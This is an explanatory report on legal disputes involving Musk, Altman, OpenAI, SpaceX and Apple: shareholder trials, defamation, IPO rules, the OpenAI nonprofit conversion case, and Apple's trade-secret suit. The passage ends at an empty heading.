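SpaceX could adopt these rules because the SEC dropped its long-standing opposition to mandatory shareholder arbitration in September 2025. Whether courts will enforce them is unsettled. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026) notes that the few courts to consider a class-action ban that also applies outside arbitration have disagreed. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers are certain someone will challenge the bylaws, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. If courts uphold the rules, an investor who has lost a few hundred dollars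 will have little reason to bring a case. The SEC could still sue, and it would not have to prove that investors relied on a misstatement or lost money because of it.

### The trials over Musk's own posts

Shareholders have twice taken Musk to trial over what he wrote on Twitter. He won the first case and lost the second.

On August 7, 2018, Musk wrote that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, and added, "Funding secured." He had not secured the funding, and the SEC sued him for fraud. He settled within days. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he stepped down as chairman for at least three years. Shareholders also sued, and their case went to trial in 2023. The judge, Edward Chen, had already ruled that the statement was false and that Musk had been reckless about the truth, and he told the jurors to assume both. They still found for Musk after deliberating for less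 than two hours. Fox Business' *Elon Musk misled Twitter investors ahead of acquisition, jury says* cites the trial as an example of his preference for fighting shareholders in court over settling.

The other case came from Musk's purchase of Twitter. Its board accepted his offer of $54.20 a share on April 25, 2022. On May 13 he wrote that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until Twitter showed that fake and spam accounts made up less than 5 percent of its users, and the shares fell 9.7 percent that day. On May 17 he wrote that the deal "cannot move forward" without that proof. Shareholders who sold at the lower prices said he used the fake accounts as a pretext to pay less or back out. He completed the purchase in October at the original price.

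On March 20, 2026, a San Francisco jury found Musk liable for both posts. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury rejected two of the four fraud claims, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it found he had not "schemed" to mislead investors. The D&O Diary's *Jury in Rare Securities Suit Trial Finds Musk Misled Twitter Investors* (2026) stresses that such class actions seldom reach a verdict. Musk had testified that he would plead guilty to "stupid tweets" but thought they would have no material effect, and his lawyers called the verdict "a bump in the road", according to KRDO.

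Law360's *Musk Fights Uphill To Toss Fraud Verdict Of Twitter Buyout* reported that Judge Charles Breyer said at a later hearing that it was "readily apparent" Musk was liable. On July 6, five days before Musk called Altman a scammer, Breyer upheld the jury's finding that Musk had defrauded investors with his May 13 post. He cleared Musk over the May 17 post because the share price had not reacted to it, so investors had not lost money, according to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026).

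Musk has appealed the Twitter fraud verdict, arguing in a brief filed on November 23 that nothing linked the fall in Twitter's shares to anything false in his post, and that many investors probably never relied on the post, according to *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026). One of the shareholders' lawyers has said Musk might owe $2.6 billion plus interest. A separate suit in Manhattan accuses him of disclosing his first purchases of Twitter stock too late.

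The verdict is legitimate evidence of how carefully Musk speaks to investors, but it provides little evidence about orbital data centers. Both trials were about claims he had presented as current fact, that funding was secured in one and that a deal was on hold in the other. In July he was making a forecast, which the law protects far more. In the Tesla case, he won even though the court had already ruled that his words were false.

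### Whether "scammer" is defamatory

To win a defamation case, a person must prove that someone published a false statement of fact about him that damaged his reputation. Altman and Musk are both public figures, so each would also need clear and convincing evidence of "actual malice", meaning that the other man knew his statement was false or seriously doubted it.

The leading case on separating fact from opinion is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), which a high school wrestling coach brought after a newspaper columnist implied he had lied under oath. The Supreme Court ruled that writers can't protect themselves by adding "in my opinion", because calling someone a liar implies facts that can be checked. But it kept the protection for exaggeration and insults that no reasonable reader would take literally. The Court had earlier protected a newspaper that printed the word "blackmail" about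 a developer's hard bargaining, since readers could see nobody was accusing him of the crime.

In *McCabe v. Rattiner* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a journalist could call a real estate project a "scam", partly because the word has no precise meaning. That decision came before *Milkovich*, but its reasoning fits a rhyming nickname in an exchange of taunts on X. Altman's "you're the one" is also protected, because he told readers what he based it on and they could judge SpaceX's plans for themselves.

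Musk took more of a risk with "you then stole all of Apple's phone technology", because theft can be proved or disproved in court. But Apple had made similar allegations in a lawsuit the day before, so it would be very hard to show that Musk knew he was wrong. A court would probably treat the parole remark as an insult because of the joke about visiting data centers in orbit, although taken literally it implies that Altman had a criminal record.

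Musk has already won a defamation case that was harder to defend than one over "Scam Altman" would be. In 2018 Vernon Unsworth, a British caver who had helped rescue a boys' soccer team from a flooded cave in Thailand, dismissed Musk's offer of a miniature submarine as a publicity stunt, and Musk called him "pedo guy". Unsworth sued for defamation, and as a private figure he did not have to prove actual malice. Musk testified that the phrase was a common insult in South Africa, where he grew up, and in December 2019 a Los Angeles jury found for him in under an hour. That verdict doesn't bind other courts, but if Unsworth lost over "pedo guy", a claim over "Scam Altman" would have little chance.

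### What a company can say before its IPO

Altman also had reason to be careful in July because a company preparing an IPO must follow gun-jumping rules, which limit what it can say about the offering before its registration statement, the S-1, takes effect (Debevoise, *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process*, 2026). The rules are meant to make investors rely on the S-1 rather than on publicity.

The limits are tightest before the company files publicly. It may not offer shares to the public in any form, and the SEC counts publicity that builds interest in the stock as an offer. A confidential draft like OpenAI's doesn't count as a public filing. The company can still advertise its products, publish routine factual information, announce in a few lines that it plans an offering, and ask large institutional investors whether they might buy. After it files, it can make spoken offers, but most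 written ones must follow the SEC's rules for prospectuses. It can't sell shares until the registration takes effect.

A company that breaks these rules may have to delay its IPO, and people who bought shares may be able to demand their money back. Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO in 2004, and Google had to add the full text to its prospectus, which made it legally responsible for everything they had said. When Groupon's chairman said in 2011 that the company would be "wildly profitable", Groupon had to tell investors to disregard the remark.

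Atkins has called the rules a "spider web". The SEC last made major changes to them more than 20 years ago, before executives argued with each other on social media, and he has said he would welcome changes, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). In July the SEC was still collecting public comments, so the old rules applied.

Altman's posts probably didn't break the gun-jumping rules. He said nothing about OpenAI's shares or finances, and his joke that Musk's obsession proved the quality of a new model was ordinary product promotion. Still, he was telling stock-market investors that a rival's shares rested on a bad promise, a month after his own company had announced plans to sell shares to the same people. If he had added that OpenAI was the better investment, the SEC could have treated the post as an illegal offer. The rules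 didn't restrict what Musk said about OpenAI, because they apply to the company selling the shares and those acting for it, not to its competitors.

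## Whether Altman took OpenAI from a charity

Musk spent two years in court trying to prove that Altman stole a charity, but the court never decided whether Altman had. The case produced the best evidence available, because lawyers for both sides showed the jury the founders' emails, text messages and journals. The accusation is true only if the charity lost something that belonged to it and Altman was responsible.

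### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit "not organized for the private gain of any person", in the words of its certificate of incorporation. A charity has no owners. Its directors control its assets but must use them for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general can take them to court if they don't.

The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but the nonprofit received far less. OpenAI said in 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Around 2017, Altman and Brockman concluded that training AI models might cost billions of dollars rather than the millions or tens of millions they had once expected, as the New York Times reporter Mike Isaac explained in Amanpour and Company's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman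 Trial?* (2026).

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise that money. Its first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later another $10 billion, according to Courthouse News. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a conversion that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The version the attorneys general approved closed on October 28, 2025, and turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. This kind of company has ordinary shareholders, but its directors must also consider a public purpose.

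| From | Who can profit | Who has formal control |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nobody | The nonprofit's board |
| 2019 | Investors and employees up to a cap, then the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board |
| October 2025 | Shareholders without a cap, including the nonprofit with 26 percent | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors |

New investment has since reduced the foundation's share to 22.5 percent. Microsoft owns 23.3 percent, and employees and other investors own the remaining 54.2 percent. The foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion at the time of the verdict, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Its control is weaker than it looks on paper. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* points out that the two boards have the same members except for one person, so the foundation's directors would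 mostly have to overrule themselves. (The article says Altman chairs both boards, but the chairman is Bret Taylor.)

The best argument for Musk's accusation is that the charity gave up its claim to everything above the caps. If OpenAI becomes as valuable as its leaders expect, shareholders will keep most of the money that would have gone to the charity under the caps. In exchange, the charity got an uncapped stake, a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold, and a company that could raise money more easily. Whether that was a fair exchange depends on how much OpenAI will eventually be worth, which nobody knows. The two attorneys general, whose job is to protect charitable assets, reviewed the plans for more than a year before approving them.

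Altman, whom Musk calls a thief, took no shares in the 2025 restructuring. Brockman's stake is worth about $30 billion, so if anyone at OpenAI got rich from the conversion, Brockman is a much clearer example than Altman.

### Musk's own plans for a for-profit OpenAI

OpenAI says that it never promised to stay a nonprofit forever and that Musk wanted control, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The emails strongly support the claim that Musk wanted control.

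In the late summer of 2017, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever spent about six weeks negotiating a for-profit structure. That September, Musk had a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies registered in Delaware. He wrote to the others that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman replied on September 20 that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive.

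Musk replied the same day that he had had enough. He wrote that they could either leave and start something of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop giving money until they committed to staying. Otherwise he was a "fool" paying for their startup. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

Early in 2018 Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which he thought was the only way to "hold a candle to Google". The others refused, and he left the board in February. In December he told them that without dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of staying relevant was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. A charity was unlikely to raise that much from donations.

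KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk said at trial he had supported a for-profit entity, but not one that overshadowed the nonprofit and made its leaders rich. That position is coherent, since a charity can own a business, as a museum owns its gift shop. But it is hard to reconcile with his proposals that OpenAI become a company he controlled or a division of Tesla, because neither would have been subordinate to the charity. The emails therefore undercut any claim that he opposed a for-profit OpenAI on principle.

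They don't settle Musk's claim that the others misled him. Musk had demanded a choice in September 2017, and Altman's reply is the closest thing in the emails to a promise. Two months later Brockman wrote in his journal that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", a line Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited when she sent the case to trial, according to Particle News. Brockman added that saying they were committed would be a lie if they converted three months later. He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him", referring to Musk. OpenAI says Brockman was considering whether to vote Musk off the board, which never happened because Musk left on his own.

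Brockman's journal is the most damaging document for OpenAI, but it records Brockman's thoughts, which Altman may not have shared. The timing of Musk's donations also weakens his case. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* dates them to 2015 through 2017, while Musk has counted contributions through 2020. On either count, he gave much of the money before Altman's reply, so he can't have given that money because of it.

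### The $97.4 billion bid

On February 10, 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, not for the whole company, which investors already valued at far more. OpenAI was then working out what the nonprofit should receive for giving up control, and a charity's directors must get fair value for what they sell. A high outside offer made it harder for them to accept a low price from insiders. The board rejected the offer four days later.

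OpenAI called Musk's bid a "sham" meant to disrupt its fundraising and countersued. In August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaim proceed and threw out three of Musk's claims, two of them for civil racketeering, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). The legal reporter Dorothy Atkins wrote in *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty* (2026) that, at trial, Gonzalez Rogers called the testimony Musk's lawyer had drawn out about the bid a "waste of time".

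If the sale had gone through, a private group led by Musk would have owned the assets he says belong to the public. He may have bid only to raise the price, which would have helped the charity. The charity doesn't seem to have lost money by refusing. Eight months later, its 26 percent stake in a company valued at $500 billion was worth $130 billion, a third more than Musk's group had offered, though it could not easily sell the shares.

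### What Musk took to trial

Musk first sued in California state court in February 2024, withdrew in June, and filed the federal case on August 5. He asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the conversion while the case was pending. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered him an early trial on his central claims.

Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached the jury. The first was breach of charitable trust, which means failing to use donated money for the specific purpose that the donor set and the recipient accepted. The second was unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. A third claim accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust.

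The first claim was difficult for Musk because he had nothing in writing. Fortune (2025) explained that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from converting. It also reported that when Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had given so much money without one, his lawyer Marc Toberoff said Musk's relationship with Altman was "built on trust". Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she called the charitable trust question "a toss-up" when she denied the injunction. OpenAI (2025) later asked her to rule without a trial, arguing that there was no charitable trust and that Musk had no standing to enforce one. She refused in January 2026.

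Reports of the amount Musk sought range from $134 billion to $150 billion. The lower figure comes from his expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who estimated that OpenAI had wrongly gained between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion and Microsoft between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion. The upper estimates add up to about $134 billion. To estimate OpenAI's gain, Wazzan multiplied the value of the business by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. The $150 billion figure may include punitive damages, since Courthouse News mentions both compensatory and punitive damages when reporting it.

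Until three weeks before the trial, Musk sought that money for himself. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a court brief that OpenAI's share would have come from the nonprofit, the charity he accused Altman of robbing. On April 7 he asked instead that any money go to the charity, and added his requests to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI called this an ambush and argued that he couldn't sue on the charity's behalf because Gonzalez Rogers had already dismissed his claims of that kind. The brief is one side's argument, but it quotes Musk's lawyer confirming in March that Musk wanted the same remedy on all four claims then in the case. According to the brief, the lawyer did not disagree when Gonzalez Rogers added that Musk was not seeking any other kind of remedy.

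### The testimony

The jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, opened by saying that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". William Savitt, speaking for OpenAI, replied that Musk "didn't get his way" there and sued only after starting a competitor.

Much of the trial was about whether Altman tells the truth. Several witnesses, including Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed him in 2023, described concerns about his honesty, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Molo told the jurors in his closing argument that OpenAI could not win if they didn't believe Altman. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that "all the documents corroborate" him and that none supported Musk, as Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported. Eddy overstated her case, given what Brockman had written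 in his journal.

Other evidence hurt Musk. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. Hari Sreenivasan, who interviewed Isaac for Amanpour and Company, described a message Musk sent Brockman just before the trial, promising to make Brockman and Altman the most hated men on earth. The message suggests Musk wanted to damage them whether or not he won, but it doesn't bear on what happened to the charity.

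### What the verdict decided

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on another claim that had failed. The jury was only advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have decided differently, but she accepted its finding at once and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

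The statute of limitations, or deadline for suing, was three years in this case. That period usually starts when the person suing knew, or should have known, about the harm. Musk filed on August 5, 2024, so the question was whether he knew, or should have known, before August 5, 2021. A Washington Post reporter told Bennett and Holmes in a PBS interview that this question needed a trial because the two sides disagreed about when he knew.

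Musk said he had discovered the wrongdoing later. In October 2022, after hearing that OpenAI was valued at $20 billion, he texted Altman that it was a "bait and switch". But in March 2019 Altman had sent him a draft of the announcement of the for-profit arm, and Musk had asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, when OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to its GPT-3 model, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". That public statement made it hard for him to claim, four years later, that he had no reason to suspect this.

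The verdict means Musk can't recover anything on these claims unless he wins an appeal. It doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke a promise to him, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves at the charity's expense. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). They never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted badly by trying to hire its employees for a rival. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by law professors Murray and Andhov (2026), also concludes that the core question remains unanswered.

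Musk wrote that the case had turned on a "calendar technicality", that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but this also meant the theft was not settled, because jurors can find a claim too late without first deciding that it is true. Isaac also thought "technicality" was too strong, since the deadline had been one of the main issues in the case. Such deadlines protect people who rely on an arrangement that has gone unchallenged. Between 2019 and 2024, investors put billions of dollars into a structure that Musk knew about and had not challenged in court.

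Musk could not easily get around the filing deadline by challenging OpenAI's 2025 transaction instead of its earlier restructurings. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified before trial that his concern was with the earlier restructurings, which were old enough that the deadline was a problem, and not with the 2025 transaction itself. Two attorneys general had also approved that transaction, and Musk hadn't tried to stop the final version before it closed.

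### The appeal

Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He may not be able to yet, because the trial covered only a few of the lawsuit's claims and federal courts usually allow an appeal only when a case is finished. Molo therefore planned to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal early. Musk's lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).

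In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez still wrote only that Musk had said he would appeal. As of early December 2026, the verdict stands, and there is no sign of a ruling from the Ninth Circuit. Musk's chances look poor. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when he knew about the restructuring is a question of fact. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult for this reason. He would have a better chance arguing that she applied the wrong legal rule about when the three years began.

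Musk's AI company, xAI, has an appeal against OpenAI before the Ninth Circuit, but in a different case. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) covers the August brief, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of poaching engineers to obtain xAI's secrets.

### Whether the charity was "open source"

Software is open source if anyone may read, use and change its code. The most important part of an AI model to publish is its weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with enough computing power can then run and modify the model.

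Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Musk told the court his gifts came with two fundamental terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. The commitments in OpenAI's founding documents were more qualified. The certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left its directors to decide when the commitment applied. The launch announcement said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish their work and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world.

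Musk also knew early on that the openness might not last. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup."

OpenAI published a great deal in its first years, including research papers, software tools and, by November 2019, the full weights of its language model GPT-2. It didn't release the weights of GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2023 it wouldn't disclose even the size of GPT-4. In January 2025, Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August, it released the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, for anyone to use commercially, but not their training data. Its leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, remain closed.

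OpenAI can therefore fairly be described as mostly "open source" until about 2019, and it did abandon that practice for its best models. But the term doesn't describe OpenAI's promises well, because every written commitment left room for secrecy, and Musk had agreed to some secrecy. His own AI company has also withheld the weights of its newest models. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, a month after it started selling Grok 4.

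## Whether OpenAI took Apple's technology

Musk's claim that Altman "stole all of Apple's phone technology" seems to rest entirely on the lawsuit Apple had filed the day before. Apple alleges a smaller theft by people other than Altman. Its complaint quotes strong evidence that an engineer accessed Apple's files after he left for OpenAI, and weaker evidence that OpenAI used what he found. No court has decided whether anyone took a trade secret.

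### OpenAI's plans for hardware

OpenAI built its business on software and now wants to sell a device. Tang Tan, who runs its hardware work, spent 24 years at Apple, finally as vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. Fortune (2026) reports that he told his bosses in late 2023 that he was leaving. In 2024 he and other former Apple executives founded a hardware company, io Products. Tolomia names the designer Jony Ive as another co-founder. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was buying io for about $6.5 billion, and Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer.

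Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) says that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. It also says that OpenAI arranged production with Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, and hired two other Apple suppliers, Luxshare and Goertek, to make components. OpenAI had finished its first prototypes by November 2025.

It isn't clear that OpenAI is making a phone. Its first product will be a doughnut-shaped smart speaker priced at more than $300, according to Bloomberg reporting in Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Some analysts expect a phone or another OpenAI device, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The two companies are still partners, because Apple builds ChatGPT into its software, but Apple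 says its suit has nothing to do with that agreement.

### What Apple alleges

Apple sued five defendants in federal court in San Jose: Tan, an engineer named Chang Liu, io Products, and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and public benefit corporation. IAM's *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene* (2026) reports six claims. Four are for taking trade secrets, and the other two accuse Tan and Liu of breaking the confidentiality agreements they signed as Apple employees.

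Apple's best-documented allegations concern Liu, who worked on the iPhone's electrical systems for eight years and left for OpenAI on January 22, 2026. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop. Around February 9, he found that a flaw in Apple's login system still let him into its network storage. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he wrote to Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, a former colleague who still worked at Apple. Over several weeks he downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages. One presentation covered how Apple makes and tests main logic boards, the central circuit boards in its devices, and which equipment can diagnose which faults.

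Liu allegedly used some of this access to help Peng get a job at OpenAI. He told her which confidential material to study for her interview and how to copy files without "trouble with the security team", and suggested that they talk on LINE, a private messaging app. Apple says she also kept him informed for months about its unreleased projects and choice of suppliers. She left for OpenAI in April.

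Apple based these allegations on its own server logs and on messages from laptops it owns, so they rest on more than suspicion, but it chose which messages to quote. It has little evidence of what happened next and concedes that it has "virtually no visibility" into OpenAI. In its complaint, Apple asserts that Liu used the files in his new job but doesn't identify any OpenAI design that came from them.

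The allegations against Tan are mostly about recruiting. Apple alleges that he emailed himself information about its suppliers before he left. When he interviewed Apple employees for jobs at OpenAI, he asked "What's the plan[?]" for an unannounced product, using its internal code name. He and his colleagues told candidates to bring "actual parts" for "show and tell", including batteries, logic boards and metal shields. One candidate wrote that he hadn't known they could take parts out of the office. Tan also had an internal document, marked "Need to Know", on how Apple checks departing employees, and OpenAI allegedly passed it to recruits before they gave notice.

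The parts are less damaging than they sound, because a battery from an iPhone already on sale reveals little that a competitor couldn't learn lawfully by buying the phone and taking it apart. Apple doesn't say in the complaint whether the parts came from unreleased products. Tan's question about a code-named product is harder to explain innocently, because he was asking a current Apple employee about something Apple had not announced.

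Apple also accuses OpenAI of trying to get its technology through Apple's suppliers. One partner finishes metal for Apple using a secret, multi-step process that gives Apple's products their look and feel. OpenAI or io allegedly got this partner to perform the process for OpenAI by misleading it into believing that Apple had agreed. OpenAI then asked another supplier, which works with Apple on power and batteries, questions that Apple says only insiders would know to ask. The metal-finishing claim is Apple's most direct allegation that OpenAI used a secret for its own hardware. But the complaint doesn't name the partner, and it quotes no message or document to support this claim, as it does for the claims about Liu and Tan.

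Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February to raise its concerns and got no answer. If that is true, OpenAI kept recruiting after the warning, since Peng arrived two months later.

Apple has not put a figure on its losses. It wants the court to stop the defendants from using its secrets, make them return its property, and award compensation based on what Apple lost, what OpenAI gained, or a reasonable fee for using the secrets. It also wants exemplary damages, which punish deliberate wrongdoing. Liu's employment contract sends disputes to arbitration, except for requests for temporary court orders, so a jury may never decide what he owes.

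### What Apple must prove

The main law in the case is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that the dispute isn't mainly about AI models, the technology most people associate with OpenAI. Apple's hardware secrets are nevertheless the kind of information the act covers, if Apple can prove the following:

1. **The information was a trade secret.** It must be valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily work it out, and Apple must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Apple cites its confidentiality agreements, restricted folders, code names and locked buildings. OpenAI could reply that a login system that admitted a former employee was not secure, but the law requires reasonable protection, which can still have an unknown flaw.
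2. **The defendant misappropriated it.** Acquiring a secret by improper means is enough, even if the defendant never uses it. Improper means include theft, misrepresentation and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. Independent invention and taking apart a product bought in a shop are both lawful.
3. **The defendant knew or had reason to know** that the information had been improperly obtained or was subject to a duty of secrecy. Liu and Tan had both signed Apple's agreement. For OpenAI, the February letter matters most here.

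Apple must also connect the secrets to products sold across state or national borders, which is easy for the iPhone. To collect damages, it must show that it suffered a loss or that the defendants gained.

California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, which is one reason Silicon Valley companies hire so freely from each other. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters in *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that OpenAI's hiring of hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal there. He added that it would be "a problem for OpenAI" if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them. Any of the 400 hires could have taken secrets, but their number isn't evidence that any of them did.

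Suppose an Apple engineer has spent eight years learning how logic boards fail and has become good at finding the faults. She can take that skill to OpenAI, but not the presentation listing Apple's test equipment and what each machine detects. Memorizing the list wouldn't make it hers, although Apple would find memorization much harder to prove than a download. The federal act also forbids judges to keep someone out of a job merely because of what that person knows.

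Proving that Liu took files would not automatically prove a case against OpenAI. An employer is generally responsible for what employees do as part of their jobs, and OpenAI could argue that Liu was helping a friend prepare for an interview, which was not part of his job. OpenAI would have more trouble distancing itself from Tan, a senior executive who was recruiting for the company when he allegedly asked about Apple's plans.

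OpenAI might also argue that Apple waited while OpenAI spent two years building a hardware business. A lawyer named Dyck, quoted by IAM, called that "a very weak" argument, partly because each new act of misappropriation restarts the clock for bringing a claim.

### From the August motion to the October agreement

On August 3 Apple asked Judge Edward Davila for a preliminary injunction to stop the defendants from obtaining, using or disclosing its confidential information. To get such an order, a company normally has to show that it will probably win the case and that, without the order, it would suffer harm money can't repair. Apple also asked for faster disclosure of evidence. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reported that Apple believed at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information. Apple called this "misappropriation at the organizational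 level". With Liu and Tan, that made at least 13 people, or about 3 percent of the former Apple employees at OpenAI.

OpenAI answered the same day in a blog post that it does "not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets". It soon asked Davila to dismiss the case. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI argued that Apple had shown neither "a protectable trade secret" nor a plausible case that any defendant had misappropriated one. At this stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. A judge had already dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI, but Apple's seems more likely to survive because it describes particular downloads and conversations and alleges misconduct by an OpenAI executive.

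On October 13, Davila granted part of Apple's request for faster disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). He gave the defendants 14 days to hand over interview guides for Apple candidates, the LINE messages between Liu and Peng, and copies of devices they had already collected, but five days for material already in hand. He also allowed Apple's lawyers to question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath.

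Davila refused to speed up Apple's request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, which he thought belonged in the ordinary exchange of evidence. Apple therefore has to wait longer for the documents most likely to show whether OpenAI used Apple's secrets in a product. Davila also said the term "Apple Originated Information" was "amorphous as currently defined" and told Apple to narrow it. He thought OpenAI's complaint that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous".

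Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu had used a file containing a trade secret in March 2026, two months after he joined OpenAI. The defendants' expert found no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform. Both could be right, since an engineer can use a file without giving it to an AI model. Apple also said that in June Liu had told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored", which might have erased evidence. The defendants replied that Apple did not claim either of them had deleted or restored anything. According to Bot Mutiny, Davila declined to choose between the experts on whether anyone had destroyed evidence, but took seriously the risk that logs and other traces could disappear.

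At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction, but he called Apple's proposal to inspect every device and file store that held its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, answered that OpenAI didn't have "400 bad apples" but a few, and that it knew who they were, Claims Journal reported. Apple's complaint had called OpenAI's hardware business "rotten to its core", a much broader accusation than the one Desmarais made while trying to make the inspection sound manageable.

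OpenAI then offered much of what Apple wanted. At the hearing, OpenAI volunteered not to use the disputed material while the case continues, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Mendes (2026) in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. It also agreed to collect forensic images (exact copies of all stored data) from 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

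The two sides put an agreement in writing on October 15, and Davila approved it the next day. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) lists the agreement's terms. The defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information and not to destroy evidence. They also agreed to submit images of employees' devices and accounts that hold Apple information, so that Apple's expert could inspect them. Davila then declared Apple's request for an injunction moot, meaning he no longer needed to decide it.

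Apple thus got most of the protection it had asked for, but not the ruling it seemed about to win. The agreement is not an admission by OpenAI. A company with no stolen files gives up little by promising not to use them, and OpenAI, with its IPO ahead, had good reason to avoid a judge's opinion that Apple would probably win. Davila's "highly likely" remark was about an order he never issued. Any Apple secrets on the images would contradict OpenAI's statement that it had none, which could embarrass the company, but they would not by themselves show that OpenAI had used those secrets.

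### OpenAI's accusation against Apple

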